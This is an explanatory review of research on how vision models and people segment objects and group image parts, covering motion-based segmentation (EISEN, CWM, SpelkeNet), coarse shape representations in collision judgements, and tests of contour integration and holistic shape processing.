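A photograph doesn't show which parts of a scene move together, so Chen and colleagues trained their network, EISEN, on video. A separate program estimated the *optical flow*, how far and in what direction each pixel moves between two frames. If one of two points moved and the other didn't, EISEN learned to assign them to different objects. If both moved as part of the same motion, it learned to group them. Chen and colleagues left out pairs in which neither point moved, since two resting points could lie on one object or on two. After training, EISEN could segment a single still image.

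In robot videos, a pot lid moves only when something moves it, so the robot's arm and the lid in its grip look like one object. Chen and colleagues therefore trained EISEN in rounds. The first round mostly taught it to find the arm, which moved more often than anything else. In the next round, the researchers set aside the arm's motion and treated any remaining motion as evidence of a separate object. Over three rounds, the mean IoU on robot scenes rose from 0.34 to 0.45 to 0.55. In new simulated rooms, EISEN scored 0.64 after learning from motion alone, while the best of four standard segmenters trained on the same motion scored 0.47.

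*Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* (Bear, Feigelis and colleagues, 2023) introduced Counterfactual World Modeling (CWM), which can segment an object without waiting for it to move. The model learns to predict a video frame from a complete earlier frame and about 1 percent of the patches in the later frame. To do this well, it has to infer from those few patches how everything else has moved. To segment a mug in a photograph, a researcher copies one patch of the mug into an otherwise blank second frame, slightly shifted, and has the model complete the frame. If the model shifts the whole mug, the pixels that moved form the segment.

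A single shifted patch often leaves it unclear whether the mug moved alone or together with the saucer. Bear and colleagues addressed this by adding patches that stay in place, for example on the saucer. They also pointed out that a more accurate model makes the problem worse, because objects that touch do move each other.

Venkatesh, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Physical Dynamics with Counterfactual World Modeling*, used CWM's segments to train an object detector. It reached an average precision of 8.2 on COCO, compared with 8.4 for CutLER, which extracts its segments from DINO. But the researchers cautioned that COCO's instance masks don't exactly match Spelke objects, so these scores are a poor measure of how well either method finds things that move together.

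### SpelkeBench

Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering and using Spelke segments*, built a benchmark for this purpose, SpelkeBench. They started from EntitySeg, whose annotators had outlined every coherent region in each photograph, and filtered its masks in three stages:

1. They removed background regions such as sky, ground and terrain.
2. They looked through the remaining masks and removed things that people can't ordinarily move, such as kitchen sinks, traffic signs and large fixtures.
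3. They selected 500 varied images that contained only suitable segments.

They also hand-annotated 50 images from a collection of robot recordings. They describe SpelkeBench as a set of 500 images, but it isn't clear whether that total includes the robot images.

Venkatesh and colleagues give examples of what the benchmark leaves out because it doesn't fit the definition. Segment Anything gives separate masks to shadows, camera lenses and logos on bottles, and EntitySeg includes walls, streets and fixed shelves.

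On our kitchen table, SpelkeBench would presumably include masks for both mugs and the saucer, but no separate mask for the handle. Nobody pushed the objects to test what moves together. For the EntitySeg images, the researchers used their own judgement to decide which existing masks to keep, and left the outlines as EntitySeg's annotators had drawn them.

### A virtual push, step by step

Venkatesh and colleagues also built a model, SpelkeNet, that predicts how a scene would respond to a push. It divides an image into patches 4 pixels wide and replaces each with one of 65,536 codes, or *tokens*. A second set of tokens describes how patches move. Pointer tokens give each patch's location, so the model can process patches in any order. SpelkeNet is a transformer with 7 billion parameters that learned to predict the next token in a sequence of these tokens, much as a language model predicts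 the next word. Its training data included about 7,000 hours of internet video but no segmentation masks.

The first step in finding objects is to estimate what is likely to move. For each location, SpelkeNet outputs a probability for every motion token. The probability that the location moves is the sum over all tokens that represent more than a minimal movement. The resulting map should have high values on the mugs and low values on the wall behind them.

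Next, the researchers choose a point on the map and give it a virtual push by adding a token to the sequence that encodes movement of that patch, for example to the right. They also add a token that encodes a still camera, because a camera turning to the left would also shift the whole image to the right.

SpelkeNet then predicts the motion of everything else. It picks a random location, samples a motion token from the predicted probabilities, adds the token to the sequence and repeats this at another location, so each sampled motion constrains the later ones. If someone's hand is pushed, the hand might move alone or the whole person might move, and SpelkeNet can predict either outcome on different runs. CWM gives only one prediction, which tends to be a blurry average of the two.

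In the main test, the researchers pushed each point in eight directions and ran the prediction three times per direction. To combine the results, they calculated a score for every location *u*:

*s*(*u*) = (1/*R*) Σᵣ **f**ᵣ · **m**ᵣ(*u*),

where *R* is the number of pushes, **f**ᵣ is the push as a two-dimensional arrow, and **m**ᵣ(*u*) is the average predicted motion at *u* after that push. The dot product multiplies the horizontal parts of the two arrows, multiplies the vertical parts and adds the results. It is large and positive when a location moves far in the direction of the push.

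This invented example shows three pushes on the body of a mug, each 4 pixels long. The cells give the predicted motion in pixels, with the horizontal part first.

| Push | Mug body | Handle | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (4, 0) | (3.8, 0) | (3.5, 0.2) | (0.2, 0) |
| Left (−4, 0) | (−3.9, 0.1) | (−3.5, 0) | (0.1, 0) |
| Up (0, 4) | (0, 3.7) | (0.5, 3.0) | (0, 0.1) |
| Average dot product | 15.2 | 13.3 | 0.3 |

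For the handle, the three dot products are 4 × 3.5 = 14, −4 × −3.5 = 14 and 4 × 3.0 = 12, which average 13.3. The last step is to choose a threshold with Otsu's method, which splits the scores into two groups that are each as uniform as possible. Any threshold between 0.3 and 13.3 puts the mug and its handle in the segment and leaves the table out.

Averaging over directions also removes motion unrelated to the push. Suppose SpelkeNet predicts that the second mug drifts 2 pixels to the right whichever way the push goes. The mug's dot products with the pushes are 8, −8 and 0, so its score is 0.

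The score works less well for some other movements. If a push on the rim of a plate makes it spin, the far edge moves the opposite way and gets a negative dot product, even though the plate is rigid. If a push on someone's hand moves the whole person in half of the predictions, the torso scores about half as much as the hand, so whether the torso is included in the segment depends on the threshold.

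Stacked objects are a more serious problem. When Venkatesh and colleagues pushed the bottom object in a stack, the segment included everything resting on it. They see this as a sign that SpelkeNet captures which objects support which. But a push on our saucer would then produce a segment of both the saucer and the mug, which conflicts with the 2022 definition because the mug can be lifted off. If the mug covers 1,000 pixels and the visible part of the saucer 500, the segment's IoU with a mask of the saucer would be 500/1,500, or 0.33. More pushes on the saucer wouldn't help, since the mug would move with it every time.

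### Scores on the benchmark

In the main test, each model received one point on each reference object and had to return the object's mask. *Average recall* is the share of reference objects for which the IoU passes a threshold, averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99.

The table also includes EISEN and the Flow Poke Transformer, two models from a later comparison in *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model* (Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues, 2026). The Flow Poke Transformer, from *What If* (2025), also predicts how a scene responds to a push.

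| Model | Average recall | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| SpelkeNet | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Segment Anything 2 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Flow Poke Transformer | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| DINO | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| DINOv2-Large | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| CWM | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| EISEN | 0.16 | 0.33 |

EISEN's scores are less certain than the others, because another table in the 2026 paper gives the same two numbers for CWM.

SpelkeNet beats Segment Anything 2 without having learned from any masks, but it seems to need several pushes to do so. In the 2026 paper's tests of a closely related model, one push gave a mean IoU of 0.59, below Segment Anything 2, and eight gave 0.68. A version trained without motion tokens scored 0.58, against 0.68 for the full model. The 2026 model's main scores match SpelkeNet's after rounding, but the two papers share most of their authors, so this isn't an independent replication.

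The comparison with DINO is weak evidence of what its embeddings contain. Venkatesh and colleagues made DINO's masks by thresholding its attention at the chosen point. They didn't use the kind of trained probes that recovered much more information about objects in other studies. They report that DINO tends to merge objects of the same category, so it might merge our two mugs.

Segment Anything 2 is at a different disadvantage. It produces several masks for a point, and the researchers scored only the most confident one. The model isn't given any indication that the target is the largest thing that moves as a unit, so it loses points whenever its most confident mask covers only a logo or a lens.

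A second test, in which the models received no points and had to find all the objects, suggests that this choice accounts for much of the difference. In this setting, SpelkeNet pushes many likely places and groups pixels that respond similarly across all the pushes. The researchers then paired each reference object with the best available mask.

| Model | Average precision | Average recall | Mean IoU | F1 |
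|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpelkeNet | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Segment Anything 2 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| ProMerge | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| CutLER | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

Average precision here is the share of a model's masks that match a reference object, and F1 combines precision with recall. ProMerge, like CutLER, builds its segments from the features of a self-supervised model.

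Segment Anything 2 had the best recall and mean IoU, so its output often included a good mask of the movable object. Its precision was low because it also returned many masks of other things. Some of those were probably good outlines of walls, logos or shadows, which count as errors only because SpelkeBench excludes them. SpelkeNet had the highest F1, but only 0.02 above ProMerge.

### Moving objects in photographs

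Venkatesh and colleagues also tested whether their segments are useful for editing photographs. The task in 3DEditBench, a set of 100 real images, is to move or rotate an object in three dimensions, and each edit can be compared with a correct result. An editing program needs a mask that marks which pixels to move. The researchers ran four programs with masks from SpelkeNet and from Segment Anything, and measured the IoU between the object in the edited image and in the correct one.

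| Editing program | With SpelkeNet masks | With Segment Anything masks |
|---|---|---|
| LRAS-3D | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| LightningDrag | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Diffusion-as-Shader | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| DiffusionHandles | 0.58 | 0.50 |

SpelkeNet's masks helped all four programs, including three from outside the SpelkeNet family, which is good evidence that the masks suit the task. Venkatesh and colleagues also write that the edits "align better with human expectations", but the scores they report come from comparing images with other images and involve no human ratings. The correct answer in this task is whatever physically moved, so the results can't show that people would have selected the same region.

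### Are movable units the human standard?

The best argument for movable units is practical, since a robot that clears a table has to know what else will move when it lifts something. Venkatesh and colleagues argue that ordinary segmentation datasets are a poor guide to this because their masks can merge things that move separately or split things that move as one. They also write that developmental psychology suggests people perceive the world in terms of such units, called Spelke objects. That is a claim about perception, so it needs different evidence from the practical argument.

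SpelkeBench doesn't provide that evidence, because its reference segments come from researchers applying a definition, not from observers reporting what they saw as an object. There is also no measure of how often independent judges would keep the same masks, so we don't know the noise ceiling. A mean IoU of 0.68 could be far below human agreement or fairly close to it.

People asked to divide photographs readily mark off things that SpelkeBench removes. In the study by Biswas and colleagues, participants gave the water and grass in the elk picture their own segments, which would count as errors on SpelkeBench. Attention also seems to follow objects that can't move. Egly and colleagues found a same-object advantage with rectangles that were only outlines on a screen. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that EISEN can't necessarily handle things that people rarely see move, such as houses and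 street signs.

Grouping by movement can also miss parts that matter, even if the aim is to guide action. Someone who picks up a mug has to single out the handle, but the handle never moves separately from the mug, so no push would reveal it. Hinged parts, such as a laptop's lid, are easier. In 2026, Venkatesh and colleagues used pushes to find such parts and reported a mean IoU of 0.41 on a benchmark of moving parts, against 0.29 for the Flow Poke Transformer. However, *What If* reports 0.415 for the Flow Poke Transformer on the same benchmark, even without its best scoring method. That figure may come from a version with extra training on similar images, so it's unclear which model is better.

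Moving together isn't a sufficient test either. When a mug slides across a table, its shadow slides with it, so a rule that groups pixels by their motion should put both in one segment. The Flow Poke Transformer sometimes predicts that shadows move with their objects, which *What If* lists as a problem. To exclude the shadow, the rule must also require an object to be made of matter, as Spelke's notion does. But people can follow a shadow across a wall or point to the opening of a mug, and neither is a piece of matter.

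The infant evidence supports a narrower claim than the name "Spelke segment" suggests. Young infants group visible surfaces by motion, and according to Bear and colleagues, they don't expect two stationary toys, one resting on the other, to move independently until they are almost a year old. To do well on SpelkeBench, a model must give such toys separate masks in a still photograph, which requires knowing how things usually behave when someone pushes them. Adults know this, but young infants seem not to. Bear and colleagues made a more modest case for Spelke objects, writing that no general definition of "object" is possible and offering this one as practically useful.

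One could test the stronger claim by showing two groups of people SpelkeBench photographs, each marked with a dot. One group would outline what would move if they pushed at the dot, and the other would outline the thing they see there. If the two groups drew the same masks for mugs but different ones for handles, shadows and sinks, movable units would explain some human selections well and others poorly.

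## Collision judgements and the coarseness of object shape

Pushing a mug shows that the mug and its handle move as one object, but not how precisely a person represents the mug's outline. Someone catching the mug as it falls off a table could treat it as a plain cylinder, while someone hanging it on a hook needs to know where the hole in the handle is.

Video games often store two versions of each object, a detailed one to draw on the screen and a much simpler one to calculate collisions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed in *An Approximate Representation of Objects Underlies Physical Reasoning* that people do something similar, using a detailed version called the *shape* and a simplified one called the *body*. If the body fills in some of an object's hollows, people should make predictable errors about what happens inside them.

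### Collisions inside a hollow

Li and colleagues tested this idea with eight irregular polygons that don't resemble anything familiar. Each has a concave side with a notch and a convex side that bulges outwards. In the first experiment, 147 people watched one polygon approach another and stop, at which point the second began to move. They rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the first polygon had caused the second to move.

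Ratings fell as the gap between the polygons grew, but they fell more slowly when the first polygon was heading into a notch. Li and colleagues fitted the average ratings with the curve

*C* = *a* · exp(−*D*/*b*) + *c*,

where *D* is the gap in pixels and *b* sets how slowly the rating falls. The value of *b* was 41.6 for notches and 20.6 for convex sides. At a gap of 20 pixels, the two curves give ratings of 4.7 and 3.8. A convex side would get 4.7 at a gap of about 12 pixels, so people responded as if the notch were shallower than it was.

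The second experiment measured when people expected two shapes to collide. Li and colleagues recruited 226 people and kept 178 after excluding those who failed check questions or responded erratically. In each video, two polygons sat still for 1.6 seconds. One then faded from view while the other moved towards it at a constant speed, and participants pressed the space bar when they thought the two had met. The 96 test videos formed 48 pairs. Both videos in a pair had the same motion and true collision time, but in one the moving polygon hit a notch and in the other it hit a convex side. Anyone who used the exact outlines would respond at the same time to both.

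People responded earlier to the notch. A later analysis of these data, *Modeling the Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* (Gizdov, Procopio and colleagues, 2026), put the average difference at 31 milliseconds (95 percent confidence interval 23 to 40). In that time the moving polygon covered only about 3 percent of its own length. The difference varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 57 milliseconds. If the differences followed a normal distribution, about three people in ten would show the opposite pattern, though some of that would be measurement noise.

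After Li and colleagues corrected each person's responses for their usual error when both polygons stayed visible, people were 2 milliseconds late for notches and 34 milliseconds late for convex sides. This is a little surprising, because people who filled in the notches but were otherwise accurate would have been early for notches and on time for convex sides. A general delay of about 34 milliseconds would explain the mismatch. But people might also represent protruding corners as shorter than they are, which would make those collisions seem later. The difference between the two conditions can't distinguish these explanations.

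The difference also grew with the true collision time, from 21 milliseconds for the earliest collisions to 53 for the latest. Li and colleagues suggest that the remembered outline gets coarser while the polygon is out of sight, though they accept that other explanations are possible.

### Changes inside a hollow

If people fill in the hollows of a shape, they should also be worse at noticing changes inside them. To test this, Li and colleagues showed 56 people a polygon that passed behind a screen and sometimes came out with a small piece added. People noticed the piece 19 percentage points less often when it filled the innermost part of a hollow than when it sat on a convex edge. When it lay inside a large hollow but left the innermost part open, they noticed it about as often as on a convex edge. This suggests that people fill in only the deepest part of a hollow, whereas the *convex hull*,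 the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around the polygon, fills in all of it.

Another 50 people did a version without motion. They saw a polygon for one second, a blank screen for two seconds and then the same or a changed polygon for one second. Li and colleagues expected the disadvantage for notches to shrink, because nobody had to track a moving object. People did better overall, but the disadvantage did not shrink reliably, so it may have more to do with visual memory than with physical reasoning. In a third version, people compared two polygons side by side with no time limit and made very few errors, in notches or elsewhere. People can evidently see the inside of a notch when they have time to look, although with so few errors any remaining disadvantage would be hard to detect.

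Older research found what looks like the opposite. Barenholtz, Cohen and colleagues (2003), in *Detection of change in shape*, reported that people notice a change much better when it adds or removes a concavity rather than a convexity. In that literature, "concavity effect" refers to this advantage, as in Vandekerckhove, Panis and Wagemans (2007), *The concavity effect is a compound of local and global effects*. Gizdov and colleagues use the term for earlier responses to collisions in a notch, which is also its meaning below.

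The two findings may be compatible. Bertamini (2005), in *Detection of change in shape and its relation to part structure*, concluded that people notice changes in the sequence of convex and concave corners along an outline, and that concave corners aren't more noticeable in themselves. These changes are probably noticeable because they alter which parts the object seems to have. A new notch in a straight edge changes the sequence, and so does a triangle added to a convex edge. A triangle added at the bottom of an existing notch may leave the notch recognisable as a notch. That would explain why people miss the triangle, even if they don't represent the object as a filled-in body. The collision times are therefore better evidence for coarse bodies than the change-detection results.

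### From masks to collision times

Gizdov and colleagues tested segmentation models against data from the 178 people in the collision task and the 50 in the motionless change-detection task. They compared 16 configurations from four families: SegFormer, DeepLabV3+, UPerNet, and DINOv2 with a small added decoder. The models have 3.7 million to 391 million parameters (learned numbers).

These models had learned from photographs and didn't reliably segment the polygons, so Gizdov and colleagues trained each one further on 500 artificial images, each showing one coloured polygon on a black background. The images resembled the stimuli shown to people but shared no shapes with them. This training lasted 945 steps, and they tested checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from different points along the way. They trained every configuration three times with different random seeds.

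The model receives only the first frame of each video, in which both polygons are visible and still, and outputs a mask for each polygon. The researchers then shift the moving polygon's mask frame by frame at its true velocity. The predicted collision time is the first frame in which the two masks share a pixel. Because the velocity is correct, any difference in predicted collision time between the two videos in a pair must come from the masks.

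The concavity effect at a true collision time *τ* is

Δ(*τ*) = *T*(*τ*, convex) − *T*(*τ*, concave),

where *T* is the average time that people or the model gave for that kind of collision. It is positive when the predicted collision comes earlier in the notch.

In an invented example, one pair of videos has a true collision time of 4,000 milliseconds and a polygon that moves 1 pixel every 10 milliseconds. The masks below are exact except for the stated error in the notch.

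| Source of the times | Convex side (ms) | Notch (ms) | Concavity effect (ms) | Difference from people (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4,034 | 4,002 | 32 | |
| Exact masks | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 | −32 |
| Notch 4 pixels too shallow | 4,000 | 3,960 | 40 | +8 |
| Notch 30 pixels too shallow | 4,000 | 3,700 | 300 | +268 |

To score a checkpoint, Gizdov and colleagues average the last column over the six true collision times, take the absolute value, and then average over the three training runs. An error of 0 means the model's average effect equals the human average of 31 milliseconds.

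### Too coarse, then too fine

Early in training, the masks fill in so much of each notch that the concavity effect is larger than in people. The effect shrinks as training continues and ends up smaller than in people. In all 16 configurations, it lay within the human confidence interval for some stretch of training. The table shows the smallest and largest model in each family, along with DINOv2 Base, which came closest to people.

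| Model | Parameters (millions) | Best step | Error (ms) | Concavity effect (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer B0 | 3.7 | 202 | 2.4 | 31.3 |
| SegFormer B5 | 84.6 | 102 | 3.0 | 32.1 |
| DeepLabV3+ R18 | 12.3 | 240 | 3.8 | 34.3 |
| DeepLabV3+ R101 | 60.4 | 94 | 6.0 | 26.0 |
| UPerNet Small | 82.0 | 68 | 14.5 | 18.5 |
| UPerNet XLarge | 391.0 | 42 | 4.3 | 26.8 |
| DINOv2 Small | 27.2 | 42 | 3.2 | 29.6 |
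| DINOv2 Base | 92.9 | 38 | 0.8 | 31.2 |
| DINOv2 Large | 310.6 | 36 | 3.1 | 28.7 |

The best match always came in roughly the first quarter of training, and for DINOv2 in the first 5 percent.

A coarse mask would fill in notches if each pixel were labelled according to the majority of pixels in a small circle around it. At the innermost point of a right-angled notch, three quarters of the circle lies on the object, so this rule extends the object into the notch. Neural networks tend to learn coarse structure before fine detail, so a briefly trained model may do something similar. The analogy is imperfect because the same rule would cut off convex corners, and Gizdov and colleagues report that these stay sharp in the models' masks.

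Further training penalises wrong pixels inside notches as much as anywhere else, so the masks approach the true outline. The true outline gives a concavity effect of zero, because both videos in a pair have the same true collision time. People show an effect of 31 milliseconds, so beyond a certain point, more accurate masks make a model's collision times less like people's.

Larger models tended to reach their best match earlier. The trend had the same direction in all four families but was statistically significant only in SegFormer, which had six sizes. The other families had three or four, too few for a sensitive test.

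The errors in the table are somewhat too low, because Gizdov and colleagues chose each best checkpoint using the same people they then compared it with. To correct this, they split the 178 participants at random into two halves, chose the checkpoint with one half and measured the error on the other. They did this 200 times in both directions. The best model in each family had an error between 5.3 and 7.6 milliseconds. Because people vary, the averages of two random halves would differ by about 7 milliseconds, so most of the remaining error could be noise in the human data. Across the 16 configurations, the chosen checkpoints were also significantly closer to the held-out people than the first and last checkpoints were.

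For change detection, Gizdov and colleagues counted a change as detected if it altered the area of a model's mask by more than 1.1 percent. Suppose a polygon's mask covers 10,000 pixels and someone adds a triangle of 300 pixels to the polygon. If the triangle is on a convex edge, the mask might grow by all 300 pixels, or 3 percent, and the change counts as detected. If the triangle is in a notch that the mask had already mostly filled, the mask might grow by only 60 pixels, or 0.6 percent, which counts as a miss.

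The researchers chose the 1.1 percent threshold by fitting one SegFormer model to the human detection rates, then used the same threshold for all the other models. All four families detected convex changes more often than concave ones, as people did. This held over a wide range of thresholds and at the final training step, when the masks were too fine to match people's collision times. The two tasks therefore show the same direction of bias but don't clearly single out the same checkpoint.

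*Towards aligned body representations in vision models* (Gizdov, Procopio and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the same group, used change detection alone. It tested seven networks and found that smaller and less trained ones responded less to changes inside notches. The gap between concave and convex changes narrowed with size and training.

### How much the match shows

Some of this result is almost guaranteed, because a model whose concavity effect starts above the human value and ends below it must come close to that value in between. If people had shown an effect of 40 milliseconds instead of 31, a slightly earlier checkpoint would probably have matched them just as well. The more informative finding is that the models resolve notches later than convex parts, so their errors go in the same direction as people's.

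Simple geometry can produce the same match. Gizdov and colleagues also altered the true masks with four standard operations and put them through the same collision test. *Closing* thickens the outline by a fixed amount and then shrinks it back, but any narrow gap that closed up stays filled. An *α-shape* is an outline with one adjustable setting that varies it from the exact shape to the convex hull. Each adjustable operation had one setting, which they fitted to the human data.

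| Operation on the true masks | Error (ms) |
|---|---|
| Closing | 1.6 |
| α-shape | 3.2 |
| Thickening alone | 4.8 |
| Convex hull | 412.8 |
| The 16 models at their best checkpoints | 0.8 to 14.5 |

The convex hull's error implies a concavity effect of about 444 milliseconds, 14 times the human effect. Saying that people represent objects as "filled in" is therefore an exaggeration for this task, because their average response corresponds to a notch only slightly too shallow.

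Thickening also does surprisingly well for a method that treats the whole outline alike, probably because it fills in a notch from both sides as well as from the bottom. Li and colleagues argued that general fuzziness about the outline wouldn't produce a difference between concave and convex collisions. The thickening result suggests that an error applied evenly all around can produce a difference of about the right average size, although Li and colleagues found that α-shapes fitted their data best among the alternatives they tried.

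Gizdov and colleagues acknowledge that the geometric operations fit equally well, but argue that the models also help explain how a general-purpose learner could arrive at such outlines. They suggest that limited resources might explain the coarse outlines in people too. But even the smallest SegFormer, with 3.7 million parameters, eventually produced masks that were too fine, and among these models only stopping the training early kept the outlines coarse. A model stopped early in training is an odd comparison for an adult who has decades of visual experience and can tell the notches apart when the polygons are side by side.

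A better explanation may be that people perceive the detail and then lose it or don't use it. The effect grows from 21 milliseconds for the earliest collisions to 53 for the latest, which fits with forgetting. The models have nothing comparable, because they process one still frame. A model with an effect of 31 milliseconds at every collision time would be about 10 milliseconds too high for the earliest collisions and 22 too low for the latest. Gizdov and colleagues average over collision times for this reason, so a low error only shows that a model matches people on average. A more demanding test would be whether people respond earliest to the polygons whose notches a model fills in most.

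The experiment also provides little evidence about what these networks learn from photographs. When Gizdov and colleagues trained DINOv2 on the polygons from random starting weights, it matched held-out people as well as the version pretrained on natural images. The coarse-to-fine sequence therefore seems to come from learning to segment flat polygons of a single colour. It is still unknown whether people and models simplify a mug, which has a handle, depth and a familiar use, in the same way.

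### Different outlines for different tasks

In Li and colleagues' experiments, the best-fitting α-shape added 21.9 percent to the polygon's area for judgements of causation, between 7.9 and 11.9 percent for collision times, and 4.6 percent for changes behind the screen. They warn against taking these amounts literally, since people probably don't compute α-shapes. Still, all three results fall between the exact outline and the convex hull, and there is no obvious reason to expect the same level of detail in every task.

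An outline that adds 7.9 to 11.9 percent to an object's true area predicts people's collision-time responses better than a pixel-perfect mask does. But its intersection over union with the true mask, the usual score for masks, is 0.93 to 0.89 out of a possible 1. Mask benchmarks therefore give higher scores for accuracy that can make a model's physical predictions less human-like.

How people treat a hollow can also depend on how they think it arose. In *Visual perception of shape altered by inferred causal history*, people saw complete irregular objects, versions with a piece bitten out, and versions with the edge of the bite smoothed to look like part of the object. The bitten and smoothed versions had similar outlines, but people tended to perceive the parts of a bitten object much as they did those of the complete one. *Shape recognition* reviews other studies in which concavities mattered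 more, convexities mattered more, or neither did, depending on the task.

Li and colleagues expect the outline's precision to vary within a single object too. Someone who hangs up a cup needs to represent the handle precisely but can ignore the exact shape of the hollow that holds the liquid. A robot that hangs up cups would also need to represent the handle accurately. A coarser outline might help it predict when a person will reach for a falling cup, but the average effect was 31 milliseconds, so the improvement would probably be small.

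## Controlled stimuli that isolate one grouping cue

In most photographs of a mug, the body and the handle share a colour, lie close together and belong to a familiar kind of object. A model could group their patches by texture, position or category alone, and its score wouldn't show which it used. Researchers therefore make artificial images in which only one cue gives the answer. For example, if they replace the mug with short dashes along its outline, the model can't use the mug's colour or texture.

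Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, point out that unnatural images have been useful in research. Neuroscientists used simple bars to find out what individual neurons respond to, and machine-learning researchers used altered pictures to discover that many networks rely heavily on texture. But models may have seen few such images in training, so a model that fails on the dashed mug may be unable to join the dashes, or it may be unused to pictures made of dashes.

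Most of the tests below also require identifying an object rather than marking where it ends or which parts belong to it, so they measure grouping only to the extent that recognition depends on it.

### Joining fragments into an outline

*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people and models can recognise an object from pieces of its outline, an ability called contour integration. It used 48 everyday objects from 12 categories, such as cups, pans and boots. The pieces were either short segments that followed the direction of the outline or dots with no direction, called phosphenes. The number of pieces ranged from 12 to 100 percent of the maximum that fitted without overlap.

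Fifty people took part, 25 for each version. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and then chose one of the 12 categories, so guessing would be right 8.3 percent of the time. The researchers tested 1,038 models by training a linear readout for each on 120 other fragmented pictures at each level of fragmentation. For the 621 models that output ImageNet labels, they also tested the models' own outputs by translating those labels into the 12 categories.

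Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pieces. The lines that Lonnqvist and colleagues fitted to the results imply these averages:

| Share of pieces shown | People | Models with a trained readout | Models' own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 25% | 7% |
| 35% | 52% | 35% | 11% |
| 100% | 83% | 44% | 15% |

Lonnqvist and colleagues write that with 35 percent of the pieces, models were barely above chance even with a trained readout, but accuracy on their own fitted line is about four times chance. The embeddings evidently contain a fair amount of information about the fragmented object that the models' own labels don't reflect. Individual models varied widely, and GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, came close to human accuracy without training on the task.

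Both people and models did better with segments than with dots. Lonnqvist and colleagues call this difference the *integration bias*. For example, a model that scores 60 percent on segments and 50 percent on dots has a bias of 10 points. The bias was larger in people than in the average model, and larger in models with more training data (a correlation of 0.59). Overall accuracy correlated more strongly with the amount of training data (0.81) than with computation per image (0.33), and architecture made little difference. Lonnqvist and colleagues conclude that models can learn contour integration from enough data, without special wiring for it.

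The correlations probably overstate how specific this learning is. The researchers trained 514 of the models, some on only a few hundred images. A model that has learned little will be near chance on both versions, so it can't show much of an integration bias. In a subset of 50 models, the bias also correlated at 0.67 with ImageNet accuracy. A segment also gives the local direction of the outline, which could help a model that never joins one segment to the next. A useful control would keep the segments in place but turn each one to a random angle.

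A training experiment provides better causal evidence. Lonnqvist and colleagues added fragmented pictures to the training of a small convolutional network. The network then acquired an integration bias and relied on shape more than a network trained specifically to use shape, but it became slightly worse at recognising ordinary colour pictures. Adding pictures of complete outlines had little or no effect, so the gain didn't come just from practice with line drawings.

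Tartaglini and Lepori used artificial images that separate continuity from proximity and similarity to look for the grouping mechanism in vision transformers. They found attention heads that follow a continuous curve from patch to patch, in models with quite different training objectives. Switching these heads off often weakened the same-object signal mainly in images where continuity could help identify the object. This is closer to a test of grouping than a recognition task is, because it concerns which patches belong together.

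### Illusory figures and scrambled layouts

*From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) examined several Gestalt cues in MAE. One of the images was the Kanizsa triangle, in which three black discs with wedges cut out make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. The researchers compressed the activations of an attention head to three numbers per location and displayed them as colours. The triangle stood out from its surroundings when the wedges lined up, but not when they didn't. In a picture of a dotted curve, the activations in the gaps were similar to those at the dots.

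These pictures are suggestive, but they come from a few hand-made images and selected parts of the network, with no count of failures. More broadly, *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (Arnold and Gröbner, 2026) describes the extent of closure in vision models as actively debated and the evidence for grouping by proximity as mixed.

Li and colleagues therefore built a larger test of a more general ability, sensitivity to the layout of a whole image. Each trial has one intact photograph and two synthetic versions of it that keep the local textures but scramble their arrangement. A model passes if its final-layer embedding of the intact photograph is the least similar to the other two. Thirty-two people did the same task over 16,800 trials. They saw the three images for 800 milliseconds and had two seconds in all to choose the most different one. A catch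 trial followed every ten trials, with the scrambled image as the odd one out, so that people couldn't just look for the intact photograph.

Most supervised models did worse than people. MAE and CLIP did much better than supervised models, and sometimes better than people, while DINOv2 did significantly worse than MAE and CLIP. Training MAE and CLIP models further to classify images lowered their scores. In one convolutional network, Li and colleagues reversed most of this loss by keeping only the strongest 20 to 30 percent of activations in some layers, which raised its score from 69.8 to 94.6 percent. Larger models weren't consistently better. The best model, an MAE transformer with about 600 million parameters, beat a CLIP model with 1.8 billion.

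Li and colleagues acknowledge that this test doesn't measure any Gestalt law directly. It may not require much sensitivity to layout either. The scrambled images start as random noise, which a program adjusts to match the photograph's textures. To save time, the researchers used 10 rounds of adjustment instead of 100, so some noise may remain and reveal which images are scrambled. Early layers of supervised transformers scored almost 100 percent, which would be easy to explain if simple features were enough to tell the images apart. Repeating the test with scrambled images made using the full 100 rounds would show how much the leftover noise matters.

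### The same pieces in a different order

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) held texture constant by using an image generator to make 16 square pieces that form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Both pictures contain the same pieces, so only their arrangement determines the animal.

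The dataset has 72 such pairs from nine animal categories. A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both pictures correctly:

score = (pairs with both pictures correct) / (all pairs).

A model that relied only on the pieces would give the same answer for both pictures. If that answer were "wolf", it would be right about one picture but get no credit for the pair. Random guessing would score 1.2 percent (1/9 × 1/9).

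| Model | Pairs with both correct |
|---|---|
| SigLIP transformer, trained on images and text | 77.8% |
| DINOv2 transformer | 61.1% |
| Supervised transformer | 23.6% |
| ResNet-50, a supervised convolutional network | 16.7% |
| BagNets, which use only small local regions | 1.4 to 5.5% |

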